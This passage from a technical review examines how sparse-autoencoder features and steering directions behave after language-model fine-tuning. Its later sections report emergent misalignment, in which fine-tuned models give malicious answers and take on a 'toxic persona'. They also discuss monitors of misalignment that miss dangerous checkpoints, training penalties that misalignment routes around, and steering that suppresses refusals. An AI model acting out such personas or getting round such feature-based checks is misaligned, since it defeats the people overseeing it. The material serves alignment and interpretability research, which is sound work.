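Rofin and colleagues also varied the learning rate. At the same training loss, models trained with higher rates had drifted further from the base model by both measures. Code drift therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the task. Chopra used one learning rate throughout, so the similarities in the table could have been higher or lower at another rate, even if the models had learned the tasks equally well.

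### Does every change in the code matter?

A change in a frozen SAE's code proves that the activations changed. Chopra calls such a change "a genuine representational shift" and concludes that fine-tuning has rewritten specific concepts, but to support that conclusion, the codes would have to change more than they would after any other disturbance of the same size.

The natural control is a random perturbation of equal size:

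1. For each token, measure the distance between the original and fine-tuned activations.
2. Add a vector of that length, in a random direction, to the original activation.
3. Encode the result with the frozen SAE and compare it with the original code.

Chopra did not run the random-perturbation control. If the random perturbation also lowered the code similarity to 0.56 at layer 22, the drop would reflect only how far the activations moved and how sensitive the SAE is, not what fine-tuning did. If the similarity stayed at 0.90, fine-tuning would have moved the activations along directions to which the SAE is unusually sensitive.

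However, a random direction is a weak baseline. Gemma 3 1B's activations have 1,152 dimensions, so a random vector of length d typically has a component of about d/√1,152, or d/34, along any one encoder row. A vector of the same length that points along the row moves that feature's score about 34 times as much. Since trained models produce structured changes, fine-tuning would probably change the codes more than random noise would, even if it did nothing specific to the task.

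Experiments on images support this concern. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) measured how far a sparse code moved when an image changed very slightly. The code was most sensitive to image distortions, less to changes towards another randomly chosen image, and least to random noise. The raw images were equally sensitive to all three. Language-model SAEs may behave differently, but the result suggests a second control, which is to scale the difference between the activations of two unrelated tokens to the right length and add it to the original activation. This would show how the code responds to a structured change unrelated to fine-tuning.

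Deliberately chosen changes can have much larger effects than either control. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny, targeted changes to the input could manipulate the SAE's code without notably affecting the model's activations. Fine-tuning does not search for such changes, so their result shows only that a large change in the code doesn't require a large change in the model's activations.

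### Rounding the weights also changes features

Quantization is a more realistic comparison. It stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and is not meant to teach the model anything. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied frozen SAEs to Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding their weights to between four and eight bits. For every feature that fired on more than one token in 1,000, Duan correlated its activations in the original and rounded models on the same text. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

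The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Between 0.5 and 0.9 | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
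| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At six bits, nearly half of the features no longer met the threshold for survival, but none counted as damaged. Most features had become noisier versions of themselves. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. In Pythia at six bits, 80% of features survived with a threshold of 0.80 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

Duan's main claim is that perplexity can stay the same or improve while features degrade, as it did at seven bits. The perplexity figures need some caution, because Gemma's was 459 before any rounding, compared with 68 for Pythia, a model about 30 times smaller. The two models tokenize text differently and Duan gave Gemma shorter passages, but a gap this large suggests that something in the setup hurt Gemma's predictions. Longer contexts lowered its perplexity to 46, and rounding to seven bits still improved it. Duan's claim may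 well hold, but a model that predicted normally before rounding would be a better test.

The comparison with pruning is more useful for interpreting fine-tuning. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which is very different from rounding. Duan pruned each model until its perplexity roughly matched that of the six-bit version, then ranked the features by how much each method had degraded them. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 in both models. A feature's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of its survival. In Gemma at six bits, 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest.

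Duan infers that a feature's vulnerability depends on how strong its signal is relative to the disturbance, not on how the weights changed. Fine-tuning also changes weights, so some of the code drift it causes is probably this general degradation of weak features. The pattern across layers is consistent with this. At six bits, 99.95% of Pythia's features survived at layer 2 but only 62.4% at layer 4. Chopra's codes also drifted more in deeper layers, as would happen with any weight change whose effects accumulate from layer to layer.

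Duan's null test compared the original model with itself and found a correlation of 1 for every feature. This rules out errors in the measurement but does not show how features respond to a generic disturbance. A study of fine-tuning could use the rounded or pruned models to measure that response. An experimenter could round the base model until its activations had moved as far as the fine-tuned model's, then check whether the same features had changed in both. Features that changed only after fine-tuning would be better candidates for what the model had learned.

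### Which features did fine-tuning change?

Chopra tried to identify the affected features by first finding the main directions in which the activations had moved. The method subtracts the original activation from the fine-tuned one at every token, stacks the differences as rows of a matrix, and subtracts the average difference from each row. A singular value decomposition of this matrix then gives perpendicular directions vᵢ, ordered by how much of the remaining variation each accounts for. Direction vᵢ accounts for a share σᵢ² / Σ σₖ², where σᵢ is its singular value.

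The leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of this variation at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning makes broad, simple changes in early layers and more varied changes in later ones.

Because the method subtracts the average difference first, these percentages leave out any shift common to all tokens. If fine-tuning had moved every activation by the same vector, the decomposition would find nothing. Outlier tokens could account for the dominant direction at layer 7. The BOS token, for instance, cannot attend to any other token, so fine-tuning changes its activation in the same way in every example. These differences, which may be very large, would form a single leading direction, and Chopra's method does not exclude such tokens. Repeating the decomposition without them would show whether they produce the dominant direction.

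The next step was to find out which features each direction affects. Chopra took 500 original activations and moved each by one standard deviation along vᵢ:

x′ = x + (σᵢ / √N) vᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the decomposition. A feature "flips" if it is active on only one of x and x′. For each direction, Chopra averaged the number of flips per token, then selected the directions whose average was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for all directions. For each selected direction, Chopra kept the ten features that flipped most often and used a language model to sort their descriptions into seven categories, such as code, reasoning and safety.

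Chopra concludes from the totals that safety training affects early layers more than other fine-tuning does. WildJailbreak had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3. The ratios for the other tasks were between 0.2 and 1. But every total is ten times the number of selected directions, because the method keeps ten features for each. The ratio of 3 therefore means that three directions passed the cutoff at layer 7 and one did at layer 22. It doesn't measure how many features flipped. The tool-calling total of 50 at layer 22 might come from a fallback rule, which selects five directions when none passes the cutoff.

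Chopra's own code similarities do not support the conclusion either. The WildJailbreak codes changed much more at layer 22 (similarity 0.707) than at layer 7 (similarity 0.898). At layer 7, they also changed slightly less than the codes for GSM8K and MultiNLI.

The other main finding is that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. At layer 22, code features made up four of the ten flipped features for MultiNLI (40%) and five of the 20 for GSM8K (25%), although neither task involves programming. Chopra does not report how common code features are in the whole dictionary, so it is unclear whether either share is unusually high. Features with no apparent connection to the task are also common by design, because the classifying model was instructed to use that category by default. The category's share also depended on the SAE, falling from 42.5% with the narrowest to 12% with the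 widest for tool calling at layer 22.

If some of these features flip after every kind of fine-tuning, they may simply be fragile. Duan's result makes this plausible, and Chopra's test could check it by moving activations the same distance in random directions. It would also help to move them both ways along each vᵢ, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and a step in one direction can activate features that a step in the other does not.

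### Do chat models reuse the base model's features?

Galichin and colleagues interpret code drift more positively, arguing that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new contexts instead of creating new ones. They compared base and chat versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion), and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). For each base model, they trained SAEs at three depths on 2 billion tokens of web text.

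Galichin and colleagues first measured how well the frozen SAEs reconstructed activations. Switching from web text to conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching to the chat model then added 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the new kind of text rather than from fine-tuning. The frozen SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points. The Qwen SAEs lost very little, which they attribute to the conversations in Qwen's original training data.

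The 2024 experiments had explained good transfer by the similarity of base and chat activations. To test this explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. They then calculated two ratios on these divergent tokens alone. The explained ratio is

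ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

where MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors. If it is below 1, the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The intersection ratio is

IR = |f_base ∩ f_chat| / |f_base ∪ f_chat|

where each f is the set of features active on the token in that model. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

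The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features per token, the two share about 18 of them at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues reason that the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations well, so a low overlap must mean the chat model is using different existing features.

The evidence doesn't fully support this inference, because the reconstruction scores cover all tokens while the overlap covers only the divergent ones. Suppose 15% of tokens diverge and both groups have the same variance. An overall FVU of 0.25 could then come from an FVU of 0.16 on the similar tokens and 0.76 on the divergent ones. In that case the SAE would be reconstructing the divergent tokens badly, and their low overlap could reflect a poor fit instead of reuse. The chat-model FVU was also measured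 on conversations, and the overlap on web pages. The older explanation is still consistent with these numbers, because more than 80% of tokens remained similar and could account for most of the good reconstruction.

The explained ratio does cover the divergent tokens, but an SAE can reach a typical ratio without representing anything specific to the token. If the token-specific parts in the earlier illustration had length 4 instead of 2, the cosine between the base and chat activations would be 100/116, or 0.86, so the token would count as divergent. The squared distance between the two activations would be 4² + 4² = 32. An SAE that always returned just the shared part would have a squared error of 4² = 16 and an explained ratio of 0.5, in the middle of the reported range. The real SAEs surely do better than that on most tokens, but we can only tell how much better they do on the divergent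 ones by measuring their FVU there, alongside that of an SAE trained on the chat model.

Even good reconstruction would not show feature reuse, since McCann's borrowed SAE reconstructed other models well with largely different feature activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder stays at random values throughout training. The partly random SAEs explained less of the variance, but splicing them into the model affected its loss and predictions about as much as splicing in ordinary SAEs. An SAE can therefore score well on some reconstruction measures even when its features reflect little learning.

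The intersection ratio needs a control as well. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens whose activations had moved most, so some loss of overlap was certain. The ratio also gives a weak feature at the TopK cutoff the same weight as the strongest one. Moving the base activations by the same distance in random directions would show how much overlap an SAE with 100 active features loses from the size of the shift alone. Weighting each feature by its strength would show whether the strong features changed or only the weak ones.

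### Refusal as a test of reuse

Galichin and colleagues also examined how chat models refuse harmful requests, a behaviour they acquire in fine-tuning. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on the harmful instructions, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. They combined the decoder directions of the top features, using only positive weights, to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

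The top 64 features from the chat model reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the top 64 from the base model. Only five features were on both lists. In interventions on the chat model, the combination of features from its own list influenced refusal much more than the combination from the base model's list did.

This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap ratios, because it connects specific features to a specific behaviour. The cosine of 0.51 is also well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically reach about 0.17. But the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest could consist of many weaker existing features or of something that the base model's SAE does not represent. Adding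 more features would not distinguish between these possibilities, because a large enough subset of the dictionary's 65,536 directions can approximate almost any vector.

The small overlap between the lists is harder to interpret because the two models received the instructions in different formats. The chat model's prompts used its usual chat template, and the activations came from the template's last token. The base model's prompts were plain text, and the activations came from a line break after the instruction. Some features may be on only one list because of the format rather than fine-tuning. Giving both models the same text in both formats would separate the two effects.

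## Whether features keep their meaning and steering effect after fine-tuning

A frozen SAE gives each feature the same number before and after fine-tuning, and researchers usually keep the feature's description too. If feature 500 fired on sarcasm in the original model, they take its activity in the fine-tuned model to mean sarcasm. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a feature usually still represents similar concepts after fine-tuning. They cite *Gemma Scope* in support but don't test the assumption themselves.

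### Three ways to test the assumption

Researchers can test whether a feature keeps its meaning by comparing the passages that activate it before and after fine-tuning, and whether it keeps its steering effect by steering both models at the same strength. The comparison of passages is more reliable if it includes weak activations and the rater doesn't know which model each passage came from.

A third test, ablation, removes the feature's contribution, x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ, and shows how much the output depended on it.

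These tests examine different parts of a feature. Steering never uses the encoder row, so a feature could steer the model as before but fire on completely different text. Comparing the passages a feature fires on uses only the encoder, so it doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model. Ablation uses both the encoder and the decoder direction, because the encoder determines how much of the direction is removed. If the feature has stopped firing, ablating it does nothing, even if its direction would still steer the model.

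A feature can also stay useful without keeping its meaning. Suppose a feature fires on the speech of cruel characters in the original model, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes it fire on every medical question. You could then tell the two models apart perfectly by the feature's average activation, but "cruel characters" would wrongly describe most of the text it fires on. Most published evidence is about whether features stay useful.

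### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, once fine-tuned to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a frozen SAE to look for its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features and k = 64 on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o and to copies of it fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong advice, usually with about 6,000 examples each. The misaligned models were therefore two rounds of training away from the model the SAE was trained on.

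They selected features in four steps:

1. Run 44 questions through the chat model and a fine-tuned copy, average each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtract.
2. Average the increases over nine copies trained on obviously wrong answers, rank all the features, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the chat model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and keep those that produce the most misaligned answers.
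4. Adjust the strength for each remaining feature so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.

The ten final features ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, so a large rise is a poor guide to a feature's influence on behaviour. The feature with the strongest influence ranked 10th, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It fires on quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and in chats it fires on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Six of the others relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

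Adding the toxic-persona direction made the chat model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them less misaligned, and the other nine features also worked in both directions. Steps 3 and 4 selected features for their effect on the chat model, so the effect on the misaligned copies is a check, but only a partly independent one because both effects were tested on the same 44 questions. The features also had different effects. The toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors.

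The toxic-persona feature worked very well as a warning sign of misalignment. The change in its activation separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one across the domains of wrong advice and code. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until 25% of the examples were bad for health advice and 75% for code. Copies fine-tuned on human-written data also gave some misaligned answers, mostly as their answers became incoherent, but the feature's activation barely rose in these copies. The feature therefore does not detect every route to misalignment.

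Whether the feature kept its meaning depends on how one defines meaning. Wang and colleagues based its description on the passages that activate it most in public pretraining and chat text. In the misaligned copies, it also became more active on mostly ordinary questions about hangovers, money or politics. The feature therefore drifted if its meaning is defined by the inputs that activate it. Wang and colleagues propose that it still represents the same kind of character, which the misaligned copies now adopt when answering ordinary questions. The steering results support their explanation, because the direction pushes both models the same way.

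Those results can't show whether the effect stayed the same size. Wang and colleagues steered the chat model upwards and the misaligned copies downwards, in each case using the greatest steering strength that kept incoherence within the limit. If fine-tuning had halved the effect of each unit of steering, doubling the strength could have hidden the loss.

Brief, narrow fine-tuning is also an easy case for a frozen SAE. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the models' representations to stay similar, and that longer training might require other tools. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such training leaves strong biases in a model's activations that reveal the subject of the training data. These biases appear even on unrelated text, but mixing ordinary chat data into the training set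 weakened them. A feature that stands out after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice might be much harder to find after broad, realistic training.

### A partial replication in open models

Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme had been working on the same idea and published initial results in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Their SAEs had 131,072 features and were trained on activations from the original instruction-tuned models, which were only one round of fine-tuning away from the misaligned ones. About 0.5% of the SAEs' training data resembled the misaligned material, which may have helped them learn relevant features.

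They ranked features differently from Wang and colleagues. They subtracted the original model's average activation at the last token before the reply from the misaligned model's, then calculated the cosine similarity between this difference and every decoder direction. From the 200 best matches at one layer, they picked ten by hand, based on the features' descriptions and steering effects. The Llama features included jailbreak personas, psychological manipulation and "opposite" framing. Qwen's included sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

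Setting the ten features to zero at that one layer significantly reduced the share of misaligned answers in each model without making the answers incoherent. Some misalignment remained, as expected, since the features' cosines with the average shift were only 0.08 to 0.14. If the ten directions were perpendicular to each other, they would account for only about 11% of the squared length of that shift in Llama and 9% in Qwen.

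As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned on good medical advice. In Llama, the ten features still rose surprisingly much, although less than after bad advice, so part of the rise came from fine-tuning on medical conversations in general. The ablation is better evidence that the features matter in the misaligned models because it tests their effect directly, but it doesn't show that they fire on the same kinds of text as before.

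### Predicting which subjects fine-tuning will affect

Zhang and colleagues use features to predict how training on one subject will change performance on others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with worked solutions, and compared its features at layer 25 before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Accuracy on a maths test fell quickly when they zeroed the most-changed features, but much of it remained when they zeroed random ones.

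Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes a small set of features tied to a specific ability. Both results could partly have a simpler explanation. Common, strong features dominate any total of absolute or squared changes, so the total would be concentrated even if every feature changed by the same percentage. Random features are also a weak control for the ablation. If only 2% of a dictionary is active on maths problems, a random sample of 100 features contains about two active ones, and zeroing the other 98 does nothing. A fairer control would zero features that are equally active on maths but changed little in training. Testing the ablated model on another subject would also help, because zeroing the strongest features might damage every ability.

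Their prediction method doesn't require any fine-tuning. They put two worked LIMO solutions in the prompt and find the set D of 100 features that change most, measured by

E[(fⱼ(x with examples) − fⱼ(x))²]

where E is the average over the training questions. For Qwen, 57 of these features were also among the 100 that changed most after actual fine-tuning. The overlap was much smaller when they used the model's own activation coordinates instead of SAE features. By chance alone, two sets of 100 from a large dictionary would hardly overlap, but a few very active features might change in response to almost any prompt. Examples from history or law would show how much of the overlap is specific to maths.

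The simpler version of their SAE-based transferability score for another subject is then the average total activation of those features on its questions:

STS = E[Σ fⱼ(x)], summed over the features j in D

A second version measures how much these features change when the prompt includes worked examples from that subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the scores correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance after training on LIMO, across the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. MMLU-Pro has only 14 subjects, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Maths training might also most affect the subjects with a lot of calculation, so a simple count of equations could predict the changes equally well. The score would have to outperform such a baseline to show that the SAE improves the prediction.

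The correlation is evidence that the original features contain information about which subjects training will affect. Even a perfect prediction would provide little evidence about whether features keep their meaning, because the score uses only the original model and would be the same if every feature changed its meaning during fine-tuning.

### Monitoring with trait directions instead of features

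Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that SAE features were much worse inputs for an automatic monitor than seven directions chosen in advance, even though persona features track emergent misalignment well. The seven directions represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the original model's average activation under system prompts opposing the trait from its average under prompts encouraging it, then scaled the result to length 1 and kept it fixed.

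Every ten training steps, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the last token, and measured how far the average had moved along each of seven directions. A separate regression for each language model converted these seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and a prediction above 6% triggered the alarm. They fitted the regressions to training runs on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from runs on three others. The actual rate was above 6% in 217 of those checkpoints. The language models were versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

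The table compares inputs and regression methods. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

| Input to the monitor | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
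| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| SAE features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Seven principal components | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the average shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

The trait directions clearly predicted better than the SAE monitor, but the size of the gap depended on the regression method. With ridge regression, which is linear, the trait monitor missed about half as many dangerous checkpoints as the SAE monitor and raised slightly more false alarms. The random forest, which can model interactions between inputs, greatly improved the trait monitor. Every version of the SAE monitor missed at least 31.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

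The SAE was a weak comparison. It did worse than the length of the average shift, a single number calculated from the same vector that Nghiem and colleagues fed to the SAE, so its encoding must have lost information that was useful for the task. They trained these SAEs from scratch with K = 256, even though much larger public SAEs exist for several of the models, including those from the open-model replication. They also encoded the average shift as if it were an ordinary activation, while Wang and colleagues encoded each token separately and then averaged the codes.

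The order of averaging and encoding matters because encoders have cutoffs. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and scores 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest. Encoding each prompt and then averaging the activations gives 1. Averaging the vectors first gives a score of 1, which is below the threshold, so the encoder returns 0. Similarly, with a TopK encoder, a feature that is among the k highest on a few prompts can fall outside the k highest on the averaged vector.

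The selection process also favoured the traits, because Nghiem and colleagues chose seven directions for their connection to alignment and chose the layer by how well those directions steered the model. They did not select SAE features by their effects, although Wang and colleagues had done so. A fair comparison would use a large SAE, encode each prompt separately and give the regression about ten features, selected on other data for their effect on misalignment. Without such a test, the result shows only that a small SAE with no feature selection makes a poor monitor, and does not establish that fine-tuning has changed what its features mean.

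The successful monitor doesn't rely on stable meanings either. Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the seven directions as separate tests of the named traits, and the most useful subset differs between models. The monitor also needs recalibration when the fine-tuning method or model changes. A monitor calibrated on low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which restricts weight changes to a small number of directions, missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model not used in calibration, the random forest missed all the dangerous checkpoints, but recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The seven directions remained informative in these cases, but the same movement along them no longer indicated the same behaviour.

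### Penalising feature drift during training

Some methods use a frozen SAE to control training rather than to observe its results. Ning and colleagues use one to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses its ability at earlier tasks as it learns new ones. The usual remedy, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Because a single weight can serve many unrelated purposes, Ning and colleagues penalise changes in features instead.

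Their method starts from two constraints on the average absolute change dᵢ of each feature:

dᵢ ≤ εₛ for every feature to preserve

dᵢ ≥ εₚ mᵢ for the features the new task uses

The score mᵢ, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the new task uses feature i. It comes from the feature's average activation in the original model, plus a share of the activations of features with similar decoder directions. The second constraint prevents the model from preserving everything and learning nothing. Ning and colleagues turn the constraints into two penalties for training. The "protect" penalty grows with the square of dᵢ's excess over its limit, and the "guide" penalty grows with the square of its shortfall below its minimum.

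One version stores the activations of 200 sequences from each earlier task and preserves all features on them. The other stores no earlier data and preserves the features that the new task doesn't use. Ning and colleagues tested both on TRACE, a sequence of varied tasks, with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on MedCL, a biomedical sequence, with Gemma only. The version with stored data matched or beat an existing method that also preserves SAE features, and used about a third as much compute per training step. The version without stored data had the best average performance among methods that neither keep earlier data nor add parameters for each task. For Gemma on TRACE, however, its lead over elastic weight consolidation was within the variation between random seeds. Its clearer advantage was that it stored 197 KB per task instead of 6.5 GB.

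They also tested whether a linear classifier could separate the units relevant to a task from the rest. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88 on SAE features but did no better than chance on neurons. Protecting weights constrained the features of other tasks 91% to 96% as strongly as those of the intended task, compared with 43% to 61% when protecting SAE features. These results support the claim that protecting features is more selective than protecting weights.

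They don't establish that the features keep their meaning through a long series of tasks. The version with stored data hardly depends on this. It compares the encoder's scores before the cutoff, Ex + b, and a typical SAE has many more encoder rows than the activation has dimensions. If those rows span the space, holding every score fixed also holds x fixed, whatever the individual features mean. The version without stored data depends more on the features keeping their meaning, because it uses the original model's features to decide what may change. Its penalty keeps the protected features close to their original values on the new task's text, but the penalty can't detect changes on other text or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

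### When the model gets around a fixed set of features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, apply a similar penalty to emergent misalignment. They identified 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then trained the original model on bad financial advice with the loss

L = L_task + λ E[Σ max(0, sᵢ(fᵢ − fᵢ_original))²]

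where fᵢ is the feature's activation in the model under training and sᵢ is +1 if misalignment raises the feature and −1 if misalignment lowers it. The penalty is zero as long as the features stay put or move in the safe direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to the test questions were misaligned. A moderate λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent at that setting. Penalising random features worked much less well. The same 20 features, found with the financial data alone, also reduced misalignment across six target domains, including health, legal and career advice.

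Misalignment returned with more training, even under a strong penalty. One explanation Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider is feature drift, in which the 20 features may have changed meaning, so that holding them in place no longer blocked the same behaviour. They think it more likely that the behaviour returned through features they had not penalised. They checked for drift directly by confirming that the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but individual features can change a lot while reconstruction stays good.

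Misalignment returned even when they froze all the layers after the penalised one, but replacing that layer's activations with the original model's during generation eliminated it. The change that brought misalignment back must therefore be in the penalised layer or the layers before it. When they repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned, they found new features that could steer it. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

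This supports rerouting, but feature drift could produce the same results. If the misaligned signal had turned away from the old features' encoder rows, a new search at the same layer would also find other features. Steering the later model with the original 20 features at their original strengths would help separate the explanations. If they still had their old effect, the model was probably using another route; otherwise, their effect had drifted.

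### Does a steering direction survive later training?

Effect drift also matters to anyone who releases a steered model and expects users to fine-tune it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering survives fine-tuning by writing it into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then training them further. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop. The steering directions come from contrasting prompts rather than an SAE, but each is a fixed vector in the residual stream, like an SAE decoder direction.

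One target was brevity. To find the direction d, Glass and colleagues subtracted the average activation on prompts that elicit long answers from the average on prompts that ask for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed the matrices W that write to the residual stream:

W′ = W + a d dᵀW

This multiplies each matrix's output along d by 1 + a and leaves the output at right angles to d unchanged. It can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't create a new one. Each layer has its own strength a, because a uniform strength of 1 produced degenerate text.

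Each steered model then went through two kinds of training in separate runs. One was 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instructions. The other was about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the replies. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of replies to 300 questions that request a brief summary.

| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF |
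|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Glass and colleagues define preservation as the reduction in length that remains after training, divided by the reduction from steering alone. Preservation averaged 0.73 after SFT and 1.03 after RLHF. After SFT, the three Llama models kept all of the effect, Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it.

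The preservation score doesn't account for changes in reply length that further training causes even without steering. Glass and colleagues also ran RLHF on the unsteered models, whose replies fell to an average of 95.9 tokens. After RLHF, the steered models' replies were 36.5 tokens shorter than the unsteered models', compared with 47.1 tokens shorter before it. By that measure, about 77% of the effect survived RLHF, not all of it. Glass and colleagues don't report reply lengths for unsteered models after SFT, so some of the shortening that makes preservation look perfect in the Llama models may come from SFT itself.

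The edit in the weights hardly changed in any of these runs. Glass and colleagues measured how far training had returned the weights along d to their original strength. In the brevity runs, the weights recovered by at most 0.1% after SFT, even though SOLAR's replies had returned to their original length. They also suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests. Refusals largely returned after SFT, whose data included a few refusals, but not after RLHF. The edit again stayed nearly intact. Across all 20 runs, recovery in the weights did not correlate significantly with recovery in behaviour.

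An edit can therefore stay intact and still lose its effect. SOLAR could have lost its brevity in at least two ways. The edit multiplies what the matrices write along d, so training could have changed their inputs so that they wrote less along d before the multiplication. Alternatively, the activations along d could have stayed the same while later layers stopped responding to them, and only this second case is effect drift. Measuring dᵀx on the same text before and after training would distinguish the two cases, and steering again along d would show directly whether the direction still works. Glass and colleagues suspect that the direction would no longer control the behaviour, but they did not try steering with it again.

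*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of social bias, offers more direct evidence that steering effects can change after fine-tuning. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. An aggregate score can hide this difference, so a good score after fine-tuning doesn't establish that the direction still acts on the same behaviour.

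## How much features vary between SAEs trained on the same model

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so a different random seed produces a different dictionary even when the model hasn't changed. Anyone comparing an SAE trained before fine-tuning with one trained afterwards has to know how much dictionaries vary between seeds before attributing any difference to fine-tuning.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

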